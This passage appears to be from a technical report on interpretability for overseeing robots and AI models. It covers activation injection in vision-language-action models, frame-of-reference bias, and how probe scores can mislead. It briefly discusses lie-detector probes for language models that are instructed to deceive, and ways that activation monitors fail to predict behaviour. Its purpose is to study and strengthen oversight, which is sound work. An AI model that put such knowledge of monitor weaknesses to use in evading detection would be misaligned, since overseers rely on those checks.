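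The second agent also took shortcuts through space that the first had never crossed. In episodes where the first agent had been less efficient than average, the second agent's path was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point of the first's. On the return journey, the average distance was 0.55 metres.

Much of the gain came from skipping detours. Wijmans and colleagues marked the detours by hand in 216 episodes, counting any part of a path that roughly formed a loop. They found at least one detour in 62 per cent of episodes, and the detours averaged 101 steps. To measure how much the second agent left out, the researchers took the average distance from points on the first agent's path to the second agent's path, and subtracted the average distance from points on the second agent's path to the first agent's path. A large difference means the first agent wandered into places the second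 avoided. The difference was 0.52 with the trained memory, 0.21 with an empty memory and 0.23 with an untrained network's memory.

Wijmans and colleagues conclude that the agent forgets its detours. The transplant alone doesn't establish this, because a second agent given a full memory of a dead end would also have reason to avoid it. For more direct evidence, they trained decoders to recover the agent's earlier positions, up to 256 steps back, from its current memory. The decoders made systematic errors on detours, and in the paper's illustrated example, a decoder was less confident that the agent had visited places on a detour than places on the rest of its route.

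An overseer may care most about the robot's detours. For example, a hospital might want to know whether a delivery robot entered an isolation room on its way to the pharmacy. If the room was a dead end, the robot has no use for a record of the visit once it has found the right corridor.

Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house, using coordinates fixed to that house, and it memorised the shortest paths. It succeeded every time in that house but never in a new one. This fits the idea that fixed coordinates encourage memorising, but the experiment changed both the coordinates and the number of houses, so it can't show how much the coordinates contributed.

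The results for agents with a depth camera were mixed. An untrained network's memory scored slightly higher than a trained agent's on overlap with the true floor plan (42.9 per cent against 40.1), but lower on accuracy averaged over free and blocked space (53.1 per cent against 61.8). Wijmans and colleagues suggest that a sighted agent may keep only a sparse map because it can fill in the details by looking, which is close to what Brooks argued for in 1991. Most robots have cameras, so the blind agent's detailed map is weak evidence that their memories contain detailed maps.

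### Copying activations from one task to another

The question of frames also arises for a robot arm on a table. Its policy could aim for the red block, wherever it is, or for a fixed point above the table where the block usually is. Both work as long as the block stays in its usual place.

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, studied this in five vision-language-action models. They describe a policy that reliably puts a can of soup into a basket, but drops it off the table when they move the basket 5 centimetres. They also cite 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues, in which changing the positions of objects cut the success rate of the model π0.5 from 92–98 per cent to 8–38 per cent.

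π0.5 has a vision-language model, which processes the images and the instruction, and an "action expert" of 18 layers, which produces the next 50 movements. Grant and colleagues intervened on the expert in a procedure they call activation injection:

1. They ran the policy on task A until it succeeded, and recorded the activations of the expert's last two layers at every time step.
2. They started the policy on task B, with the scene and the instruction for B.
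3. At every time step, they overwrote the activations of those two layers with the ones recorded at the same step of task A, and let the policy compute its movements from there.
4. They compared the resulting movements with those the policy makes in normal runs of A and of B.

They used the cosine of the angle between actions to measure how closely each action's direction matched the actions from A and B. If the two cosines differed by 0.05 or less, they counted the step as a tie. The headline override rate is the share of the remaining steps in which the action was closer to A. They also report a rate for all steps, ties included, which counts an action as an override if it was closer to A by any margin.

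| Model | Override rate without ties | Override rate with ties | Success at task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% | 5.0% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |

How ties are treated makes almost no difference for π0.5, where only 0.3 per cent of steps were ties, but it changes the result for X-VLA, where 60 per cent were. The figure for GR00T is low because Grant and colleagues calculated it from the gripper's velocity instead of the action, and from fewer episodes. SmolVLA's two figures are the same because the method they used for it classified whole episodes and had no ties.

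A control experiment also makes the rates for SmolVLA and GR00T less impressive. When Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with a random vector of the same size, the actions were closer to A about half the time, as expected by chance. SmolVLA's override rate of 52.1 per cent is therefore no evidence that the model as a whole followed task A. But the rate was 78.6 per cent for injections into its action expert and 25.6 per cent for injections into its vision-language part. In all five models, the injection nearly always ruined task B, whether or not the robot followed A instead.

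The intervention on π0.5 replaces the last two layers before the output, so little of the network remains that could respond to the new scene. π0.5 produces its movements by gradually refining random noise, and when Grant and colleagues copied the starting noise along with the activations, the policy reproduced the original action exactly. The 99.6 per cent rate shows that these late activations specify movements, but not that the policy ignores the scene when it computes them normally.

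If the recorded activations formed a fixed program, shuffling their steps should greatly reduce the override rate. When Grant and colleagues shuffled them in one test on π0.5, the rate fell only from 100 to 87 per cent, and in other versions of the model it fell to between 70 and 83 per cent. Much of the effect is therefore a general pull towards the places used in task A, and less of it depends on replaying a precise path.

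### An arm that reaches for an empty spot

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real arm, a Universal Robots UR10e. They trained π0.5 on seven tabletop tasks, and it succeeded 76.2 per cent of the time. The tasks included putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one. When they injected activations from the block task but instructed the arm to move the toy, it headed for the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they injected activations from the toy task but instructed it to stack the blocks, it completed the toy task in 18 of 26 runs. In the other eight, it started towards the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm never switched tasks.

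Grant and colleagues then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 runs the arm still went to the recorded position. The gripper closed on air if nothing was there, and picked up another block if one was. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. The paper's summary of the 50 runs is that the arm grasps once and then releases at the recorded position.

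This code measures positions from a fixed point in the robot's workspace. The arm did not follow the object to its new place, so the code is not centred on the object. It also does not move with the robot's body, as "3 metres ahead" does, because the target stayed at the same point over the table as the gripper moved. For an arm bolted to a table, measuring positions from the table is equivalent to measuring them from the arm's base, so the code works until somebody moves the object or the table.

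Grant and colleagues point out that the coordinates might still be relative to the scene as a whole, which happened to line up with the workspace in their tests. Moving the whole simulated scene without changing its layout would distinguish the two possibilities, but they did not try this.

With the ordinary instruction and no injected activations, the arm reached for the displaced object. The intact policy can therefore use its cameras to correct for a move of 10 to 15 centimetres, at least on this task. The injected late activations contain the old position, presumably because the policy has already combined the camera images with the goal by that stage. An overseer who reads only the late layers may learn where the arm is going but not which object it is supposed to pick up, and so may not notice that it is about to take the wrong one.

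### Instructions that are present but outweighed

Grant and colleagues trained linear probes on the late layers of the five VLAs to identify what kind of instruction each had received, such as a normal one, a blank one or one beginning with "don't". The probes were right more than 99 per cent of the time.

The robot's behaviour often did not follow the instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it in 96.7 per cent of 30 runs, compared with 86.7 per cent under the ordinary instruction. A monitor that predicted the robot would hold still because it detected "don't" in the activations would have been wrong in 29 of the 30 runs. The probe's accuracy also doesn't show that the model represents what the instruction forbids, because a probe can recognise a sentence containing "don't" from the word alone.

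The instruction matters less when the scene makes the goal clear. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 96 per cent of the time on a set of tasks where the objects on the table largely reveal the goal, and 12 per cent of the time on a set where the same scene allows several goals. Models also differ in how well they perform without an instruction. On the first set, π0.5 succeeded 31.6 per cent of the time and SmolVLA never succeeded.

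The information about the instruction can still affect behaviour. Grant and colleagues replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, then added a single vector, calculated from runs with the real instruction, to one early layer of π0.5's vision-language model. The robot completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 runs, compared with 12 with the filler alone and 6 with a random vector. Similar edits worked on four of the five models. Grant and colleagues did not test whether such an edit could override an instruction for a different task. They also trained sparse autoencoders on all five models. Some of these made the robot fail even though they reconstructed the activations accurately.

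### Whose left and whose right

People who direct robots also use reference frames, usually without saying which one they mean. *AlloEgo-VLM* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the instruction "Find the plant right of the sofa" when the sofa faces the observer. A plant on the sofa's own right is there on the observer's left. Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, tend to use the observer's viewpoint when an instruction doesn't specify the frame. A robot that relied on such a model could go to the wrong plant, or in a factory to the wrong machine.

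The formula from the start of this section also works with the sofa in place of the robot. Suppose a man stands 5 metres in front of a camera, facing it, and a bag lies 1 metre to the left of him in the image. If the camera is at (0, 0) and points north, the man is at (0, 5) and faces south, and the bag is at (−1, 5). Subtracting the man's position gives (−1, 0), and rotating by his heading of 270 degrees puts the bag 1 metre to his right.

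Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, tested this kind of conversion on LLaVA-1.5-13B, an open model from 2023. They showed it images of a figure turned to different angles and asked about positions from the figure's point of view. The model was right every time when the figure faced roughly the same way as the camera, and wrong every time when the figure faced roughly the opposite way. Guessing would have produced some right answers, which indicates that the model consistently answered from the camera's viewpoint.

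The model failed on these figures even though it had information about their orientation. Leonard and Murray found units in the unmodified model whose activity changed smoothly with the angle of the figure. They then trained the model to produce, before answering, special tokens for the positions of the figure's shoulders and hips and the direction it faced. Accuracy on the opposite-facing figures rose from zero to between 95 and 100 per cent, depending on the version. Giving the same information in ordinary words raised it to 85 per cent, and on photographs words worked better than the tokens. Most of the improvement therefore came from making the orientation explicit, whether in tokens or in words.

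Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocentric Perceiver*, report a similar bias in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. When they withheld the image, the model's accuracy fell by 14.80 per cent on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.12 per cent on questions from other viewpoints, so the image evidently did not help with the latter. They attribute the bias to training captions, which rarely specify a frame of reference. "The bag is to the left of the man" may mean left as seen in the image in one caption and the man's own left in another.

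Wang and colleagues leave the conversion to ordinary software. Separate programs estimate the objects' positions in three dimensions and the direction the reference object faces. The software subtracts the reference object's position from the others and rotates the results to match its direction. The language model receives these coordinates as text, without the image. Wang and colleagues report gains of about 10 per cent on questions from other viewpoints. An overseer can read the coordinates and check them against the scene, although an error in the estimated direction would affect every answer.

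Chen and colleagues instead train the model to describe the relation from both viewpoints, so that a person can see which one the robot is using. These tests involve fairly small open models that are well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, and their failure rates may not carry over to those systems. The remedies all require that the system can still find out which way the reference object faces. LLaVA's activations contained this information, and the other methods could get it from the image. A robot that has kept only "3 metres ahead" has no pose to convert with, so asking it for floor-plan coordinates would not help.

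## Probing: testing whether a feature is present

An overseer can test whether a robot has kept a feature, such as a person's position on the floor plan, by training a probe to predict the feature from the robot's activations.

### Running a probe

Suppose a safety officer wants to know whether a delivery robot's latent state distinguishes scenes with a person in them. The test usually has five steps:

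1. Freeze the robot's network, so that nothing in the test changes its weights.
2. Run the robot for many episodes. Save the latent state z at each time step and label it "person" or "no person". A simulator supplies these labels automatically, but for a real robot somebody has to annotate the video.
3. Train the probe on some of the episodes. A linear probe converts its weighted sum, w·z + b, into a probability. A nonlinear probe is usually a network with one or two small hidden layers.
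4. Score the probe on the remaining episodes.
5. Compare the score with what the same kind of probe gets from baselines, such as shuffled labels, an untrained network or the raw input.

The split in step 4 has to be by episode, because consecutive frames are almost identical. If frame 200 is in the training data and frame 201 is in the test data, a probe can score well by memorising frames.

The baselines help explain a high score. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed two world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, that learn to simulate Atari games. Zhang scored the probes by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. On Breakout, a linear probe read the paddle's position from IRIS with an R² of 0.9994. But a linear probe on the raw pixels reached 0.9989, so the high score is almost no evidence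 of what IRIS learned. The result for the ball's horizontal position is more informative, since the probe scored −1.31 on raw pixels and 0.85 on IRIS.

*Excess Separability* (2026), which studies whether language models have already seen a benchmark's questions, requires a further baseline, the best classifier researchers can build from surface differences between the groups. For example, if people appeared in the robot's path only during the day shift, the officer should check how well image brightness predicts whether a person is present.

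### A good score from a code that can't tell people from boxes

No probe can distinguish a person from a box using the delivery robot's "clear / blocked" code, but the usual scores may not show this. In the table, as before, half the scenes are clear, a quarter have a box and a quarter have a person.

| What the probe does | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Accuracy on blocked scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
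| Always answers "no person" | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Answers "person" whenever the path is blocked | 75% | 83% | 50% |

An accuracy of 75 per cent is just the base rate, since three scenes in four have no person. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the probe's accuracy on "person" scenes and its accuracy on the others. The second probe gets every "person" scene and two-thirds of the others right, so it scores (1 + 2/3)/2, or 83 per cent. Another common measure, AUROC, is the probability that the probe gives a random "person" scene a higher score than a random scene without one, with ties counting as half. For this probe it is also 0.83.

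The score rises if the test includes more clear paths. Suppose 98 per cent of scenes show a clear path, 1 per cent show a box and 1 per cent show a person. The second probe then has a balanced accuracy of 99.5 per cent, though it still can't distinguish a person from a box.

Testing only on blocked scenes reveals the problem, because both probes then perform at chance. Across all scenes, the code reduces uncertainty about whether a person is present from 0.81 bits to 0.5, but only by ruling out people when the path is clear. An overseer who can see whether the robot brakes already knows whether the path is clear, so they learn nothing new from the code.

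The scenes that matter are often rare, which makes this test noisy. On 100 blocked scenes, a probe that guesses at random will score between 40 and 60 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. An officer may have to stage extra blocked scenes to get a clear result.

### Features that occur together

The same problem arises whenever the feature of interest usually comes with another one. If nearly everyone in the warehouse wears a yellow vest, a probe for people may be a probe for yellow vests. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case with lie detectors for language models. Researchers often produce lies by instructing a model to deceive, so a probe can learn to detect the instruction instead of the lie. If half the examples have each instruction, such a probe agrees with the label "the model lied" at a rate of

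½ [(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive],

where each d is the rate at which the model lies under that instruction. If the model always follows its instructions, the probe agrees every time, and its score can't distinguish it from a real lie detector. If the model lies 10 per cent of the time when told to be honest and 60 per cent of the time when told to deceive, agreement falls to 75 per cent.

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, explains why a probe's score can depend on a feature other than its target even when its AUROC is perfect. Let T be the target feature and N another feature, each either 0 or 1. A score of T + N/2 ranks every example with T = 1 above every example with T = 0, so its AUROC is 1. But the score also changes when only N changes.

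Klein measured this with probes that read a restaurant review's opinion of the service from a language model's activations. In the training data, opinions of the food and the service agreed 90 per cent of the time. Klein then tested the probes on pairs of reviews in which a person had rewritten only the opinion of the food. Among probes of Qwen2.5-7B whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, this edit moved the service score by 54 to 83 per cent of the gap between the scores for good and bad service. Among the most accurate probes trained on data in which the two opinions were uncorrelated, the shift was 2 to 28 per cent.

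Rebalancing the training data is therefore a good first step. Klein also tried choosing the probe that did best on examples where the two features disagreed. For the robot, these would be people without vests and boxes with yellow covers. In a test with biographies of surgeons and nurses, choosing the probe this way reduced the effect of changing a person's gender on the occupation score from 22 to 13 per cent of the gap, and lowered AUROC by only 0.001.

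### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it is powerful enough to learn the task itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector based on its context, and trained probes to predict whether a word was a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random type that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. The representation should not encode these random types, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

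| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points better than the linear one on the real task, but far better at memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered its score on the real task. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

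*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that control accuracy comes only from the probe. Its method, which uses a prompt instead of a separate classifier, reached 74.48 per cent on a control task. This made it look unselective, even though other tests had suggested the opposite. If control accuracy came only from the probe, the probe should be able to learn the random labels from any representation. But a random label for each word is easier to learn from a representation that makes words easy to identify.

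A control task wouldn't help the safety officer with the "clear / blocked" code, and might mislead them. If the officer gave each aisle of the warehouse a random label, the probe would score 50 per cent on this control, because the code contains nothing about aisles. The probe scores 83 per cent on the real task, so its selectivity would be 33 points, which looks excellent.

A better control is to shuffle the real labels within a group, so the officer can shuffle "person" and "no person" among the blocked scenes only. With the "clear / blocked" code, the probe gets 83 per cent balanced accuracy on both the real and the shuffled labels, so it has no selectivity against this control. With a code that separates all three scenes, it gets 100 per cent on the real labels and 83 per cent on the shuffled ones.

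*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for probes that predict whether transplanting an internal state from a language model's reasoning will succeed. Transplants of states from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. When the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, all 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The average difference in AUROC was 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

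### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. She has to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, she sends the first block of labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to compress the next block, and repeat this until Bob has every label. The total length is

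L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ pᵢ(block i+1),

where t₁ is the size of the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ(block i+1) is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels in the next one.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels for blocked scenes, half "person" and half "box". If a probe on one representation needs only 10 labels before it gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99, encoding all the labels takes about 24 bits, 10 for the first 10 labels and 14 for the rest. If a probe on another representation learns nothing until it has 500 labels, then reaches the same probability, encoding them takes about 507 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but the first representation makes the difference between people and boxes much easier to learn.

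Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's test on ELMo, whose layer 0 represents each word without its context. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real task | Accuracy, control task | Code length, real task | Code length, control task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones, but the code for the random labels was much longer. Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Changing the random seed changed which of layers 1 and 2 had the higher accuracy, but their code lengths stayed well apart.

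A short code doesn't mean that the probe has found the right feature, though. A probe could learn a very simple rule like "answer 'person' whenever the path is blocked" from a handful of examples. Description length and control tasks help with probes that are too powerful, but they don't replace testing on the scenes that matter.

### Absent, or only hard to read?

The most serious objection to probing is that the information a probe looks for may nearly always be present in some form. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) prove this for BERT, a language model, assuming that it never gives two different inputs identical vectors. One could then work out the original sentence from its vectors, so they contain all the information in the sentence, including its grammar. A randomly initialised network could meet the same assumption.

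By this argument, a probe may fail simply because the feature is hard to extract. A probe that succeeds may have computed the feature on its own, just as a large enough network could learn to find people in the raw camera image. Hewitt and Liang had already accepted that an expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from a representation that loses no information.

Pimentel and colleagues reject the usual preference for simple probes. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, any probe q gives a lower bound,

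I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R),

where T is the feature, R is the representation and H_q is the probe's average error in bits. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so they recommend the best one available, however complex. The inequality gives no upper bound, so a failed probe can't show that the mutual information is small.

But some encoders do lose information. Pimentel and colleagues ignore the limited precision of computer numbers, and their assumption doesn't hold for a system that rounds or adds noise to its code. IRIS turns each 64-by-64 image into 16 tokens, each with 512 possible values. That allows at most 144 bits, whereas an uncompressed colour image of that size takes 98,304. Many different images must therefore share a code, but an overseer can't tell from this which details were lost.

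A second reply is to change what the probe is supposed to measure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of an encrypted message. It has high mutual information with the sender's plans, but it is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. They define usable information relative to a set V of predictors that someone is able to use:

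I_V(Z → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | Z).

H_V(Y) is the lowest average error, in bits, that a predictor in V can reach without seeing Z, and H_V(Y | Z) is the lowest with Z. The difference between them is the usable information. If V contains every possible predictor, this difference is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors with a fixed error distribution, it is essentially R². Processing Z can increase usable information, as decryption does, though it can never increase mutual information.

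The two-unit code for the dime, in which the coin's face depends on whether the units agree, has 1 bit of mutual information with the dime. Its usable information is 0 bits for a linear probe and 1 bit for a small nonlinear one. Both values are correct, and which one matters depends on what will be reading the code. An overseer who wants to know what their monitor can detect should let V be the predictors that the monitor can run, but they should choose a V at least as powerful as the policy's remaining layers if they want to know what the robot's policy could use.

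The choice of probe can reverse a result. In one of DIAMOND's later layers, Zhang's linear probe for the ball's position had an R² of −0.27, while a nonlinear probe had 0.91. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a similar case in language models, where a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones in several languages. But the choice often matters little. *GENEB* (2026), which compares models of genetic sequences, reports a rank correlation of 0.964 between linear and nonlinear probe results across 143 model-task pairs.

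Pimentel and colleagues also offer a way to make the question narrower. They subtract the information that a simpler description of the input, c(R), already provides:

gain = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = I(T;R | c(R)).

In the experiments, c(R) was the word without its context. BERT's vectors gave higher estimates of information about parts of speech than this baseline in only five of eleven languages. For the robot, c(R) could be whether the path is blocked. The gain for "person" is then 0 bits from the two-way code and 0.5 bits from the three-way code. Like testing only on blocked scenes, this measures what a code reveals about "person" beyond whether the path is blocked.

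### Position and speed in three world models

In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) asked whether world models that control simple machines encode the machines' physical state. The machines were a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole, and a two-jointed arm. The researchers compared three designs: DreamerV3, which learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations; TD-MPC2, which learns from rewards without reconstruction; and LeWorldModel, which learns only to predict its own latent states. They trained each design on each machine, using either camera images or the simulator's true state as input, with four random seeds per combination, for a total of 72 models.

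For each machine, they recorded 1,000 episodes of 100 steps with random actions. They froze the models and trained a separate probe, with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, for each physical quantity. They trained the probes on 80 per cent of the episodes and tested them on the rest. They report each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a control probe trained on shuffled labels, so 100 per cent means the probe did no better than the control.

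Errors for position were between 0 and 7 per cent in most conditions, and errors for velocity between 3 and 22 per cent. Models trained on images did clearly worse on velocity than those trained on the true state, as one would expect, since a single frame doesn't show speed.

To check this explanation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider changed how many frames the cart-and-pole models received.

| Input | Velocity error, TD-MPC2 | Velocity error, LeWorldModel |
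|---|---|---|
| Three frames | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| One frame | 130.6% | 130.4% |
| One frame and the true velocity | 1.8% | 1.3% |

The one-frame result is unusually good evidence of absence because the probe failed, there was independent reason to think the input lacked the information, and the same kind of probe succeeded once the researchers supplied that information.

They also tested the opposite case, in which the information was certainly present. They scrambled the cart's true state with a nonlinear function that can be undone exactly. Linear probes did badly on the scrambled version, while nonlinear probes recovered the true state perfectly. An overseer who used only a linear probe could have concluded that the state was missing.

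Two details of the study limit what its probe scores show. For LeWorldModel with camera input, whose latent states cover several frames, the probe read three consecutive latent states at once. The probe could therefore have calculated velocity from changes in position, even if no single latent state contained velocity. The control probe used the simulator's true state as its input instead of the models' activations, so it sets a scale for chance performance but doesn't show how much the same probe could read from an untrained model.

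A low probe error also didn't guarantee good control. In a separate test with a planner, the researchers kept the representation exact but added noise to the predicted movements. The probes stayed perfect while the planner's reward fell. LeWorldModel with camera input had a position error of only about 1 per cent on the cart task and still failed it.

### Erasing a feature to see whether it matters

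A probe can detect a feature that the system doesn't use, as with the word "don't" in the instructions to VLAs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tests whether a network uses a feature by removing it from the representation and passing the edited version to the rest of the network. If behaviour changes, the network was presumably relying on the feature. The removal method, iterative null-space projection, fits a linear classifier for the feature, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. In tests on BERT, a high probe score did not mean that the model used the feature for its main task.

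Suppose the delivery robot has the three-way code. A probe for "person" scores 100 per cent, even on blocked scenes. If an officer erases the difference between person and box but keeps the difference between clear and blocked, the robot still brakes for both people and boxes. The robot's representation distinguishes people from boxes, but the robot doesn't use that distinction to decide whether to brake.

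Erasing a feature by repeated projection can also remove other information, because each round removes another direction. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares repeated projection with two more precise methods. Mean projection removes only the direction between the average activations of the two classes, and LEACE calculates a minimal edit that leaves no linear trace of the feature. In two of three cases, removing random directions hurt performance on the model's main task more than repeated projection did, so the effect of repeated projection couldn't be attributed to losing the feature. This didn't happen with mean projection or LEACE.

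Erasure can also remove too little. All three methods remove only linear information, so they would leave the two-unit code for the dime intact, and a later nonlinear layer could still use it. If the action doesn't change after linear erasure, that is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores the feature.

The fitting of the probe can cause a further problem. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that an ordinary linear probe may find a direction that the network doesn't use. Along each principal direction of the activations, the weight of a linear probe is

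w = cov / (σ² + λ/n).

Here cov is the covariance between that direction and the feature, σ² is the direction's variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a large weight. A direction with variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001 gets a weight of 10, while one with variance 1 and covariance 0.5 gets 0.5. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.01 and 0.45.

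Emneby and colleagues tested this on a toy language model and on Llama-2-7B, where the feature was a person's year of birth. They changed the activations along each probe's direction and compared the model's output with the output the change should have produced. They also trained a direction specifically to produce the right output.

| Model | Direction | Error in reading the feature | Error in output after the change |
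|---|---|---|---|
| Toy model | Probe without penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Toy model | Probe with penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Toy model | Trained on output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe without penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | Probe with penalty | 0.251 | 7.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on output | 0.689 | 6.4 |

The probes without a penalty read the feature most accurately, but changing Llama-2-7B along the direction its unpenalised probe found was no better than doing nothing. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers measured reading error on the same 8,000 examples they used for fitting, which makes the error of a probe with 4,096 weights look lower than it would on new examples. The toy model doesn't have this problem because its data included every possible short sequence. The researchers also chose the size of the penalty by its effect on the output, so the good results of the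 penalised probes depend partly on that choice.

The output also has to change in the way the edit implies. Zhang shifted IRIS's activations along probe directions and found that larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96. Zhang takes this as evidence that IRIS uses those directions, but a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more. The test therefore needs a comparison with random directions and a check that the predicted ball moves the way the shift implies.

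Probe scores can also fail to show where a system uses a feature. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers of the image-and-text model Chameleon-7B, although the effect of interventions centred on layer 5.

### What a probe result licenses

A positive result on held-out blocked scenes means that, under similar conditions, someone can use this probe to read the feature, or something that reliably accompanies it, from this layer. That may be enough to use the probe as a monitor in the same warehouse, but the officer has to test it again if the staff stop wearing yellow vests. The result does not show that the robot will treat a person differently from a box.

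A negative result means that this type of probe, trained on this amount of data, failed to find the feature at this layer. *Excess Separability* describes the consensus that this is weak evidence that the feature is absent. The evidence is stronger if larger probes and more data don't help, and if the same procedure finds the feature in the camera image, which would rule out bad labels as the cause.

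Comparing pairs of scenes is a more direct way to test whether a feature is absent. In a simulator, the officer can replace a person with a box, leave everything else the same, and compare the two latent states. If the encoder is deterministic and the latent states are identical, the encoder does not distinguish those two scenes. If the latent states differ, the difference may reflect only colour or shape, but the policy could still act on it. Without this comparison, a failed probe is not a good reason to assume that the robot must treat people and boxes alike.

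## Features that representation analysis and sparse autoencoders miss

A safety officer can train a probe only for a feature they have thought of. Other methods look for structure in the activations first, and people then interpret the results. The most common of these methods prioritise whatever makes the activations vary most, which may not be what most affects the robot's behaviour or matters most to its overseer.

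Suppose a robot's latent state has two numbers. The first is +3 when the warehouse lights are on and −3 when they are off. The second is +1 when a person is nearby and −1 when nobody is. Each condition holds half the time, independently of the other. The variance, or average squared distance from the mean, is 9 for the first number and 1 for the second. Lighting therefore accounts for 90 per cent of the total variance, although a probe could read either feature perfectly.

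Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. Researchers often plot only the first two components. In this example the first component is the lighting, so an officer who kept only that component could not identify the person.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two systems by measuring the distance between each system's internal states for every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. The systems don't need matching units, so neuroscientists can use RSA to compare AI models with brains. In the example, two scenes that differ only in lighting are 6 apart, and two that differ only in whether a person is nearby are 2 apart, so lighting dominates the distances here too.

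### An easy feature and a hard one

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) examines how networks divide variance between features that matter equally. The researchers trained a small network to report two features of a list of 32 binary inputs, each as a separate answer. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard feature was whether an odd number of four other inputs were on. The network learned to report both perfectly on new lists. The researchers then examined its last layer before the output, from which it computes each answer with a weighted sum.

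They measured how much of the variance in this layer each feature f explains:

R² = 1 − E‖φ(x) − W f(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖².

Here φ(x) is the vector of activations for input x, with its mean subtracted, E is the average over inputs, and W f(x) is the best linear prediction of the activations from the feature. A probe does the reverse, predicting the feature from the activations.

*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of these experiments, found that the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components showed two clean clusters, sorted entirely by the easy feature. When the researchers kept only those two components, the network still got the easy feature right every time but did no better than chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to beat chance on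 the hard feature.

The hard feature still controlled behaviour despite its low variance. Lampinen and colleagues could reverse the network's answer about it for every input, without changing any answer about the easy feature, by shifting the activations along the hard feature's direction. This took a smaller shift than reversing the answers about the easy feature, so a low-variance feature may be easier to disturb as well as harder to notice.

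An analyst who labelled each unit by its strongest feature might also miss the hard feature entirely. Most units responded to the easy feature, and even those that carried information about the hard one usually varied more with the easy one.

### Why the easy feature takes up more variance

One cause is that networks tend to learn simple features first, and features learned first tend to take up more variance. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated.

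The other cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For example, two networks might both compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Network A could use one unit for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", then subtract the second from the first. Network B could use one unit for "only the first is on" and another for "only the second is on", then add them.

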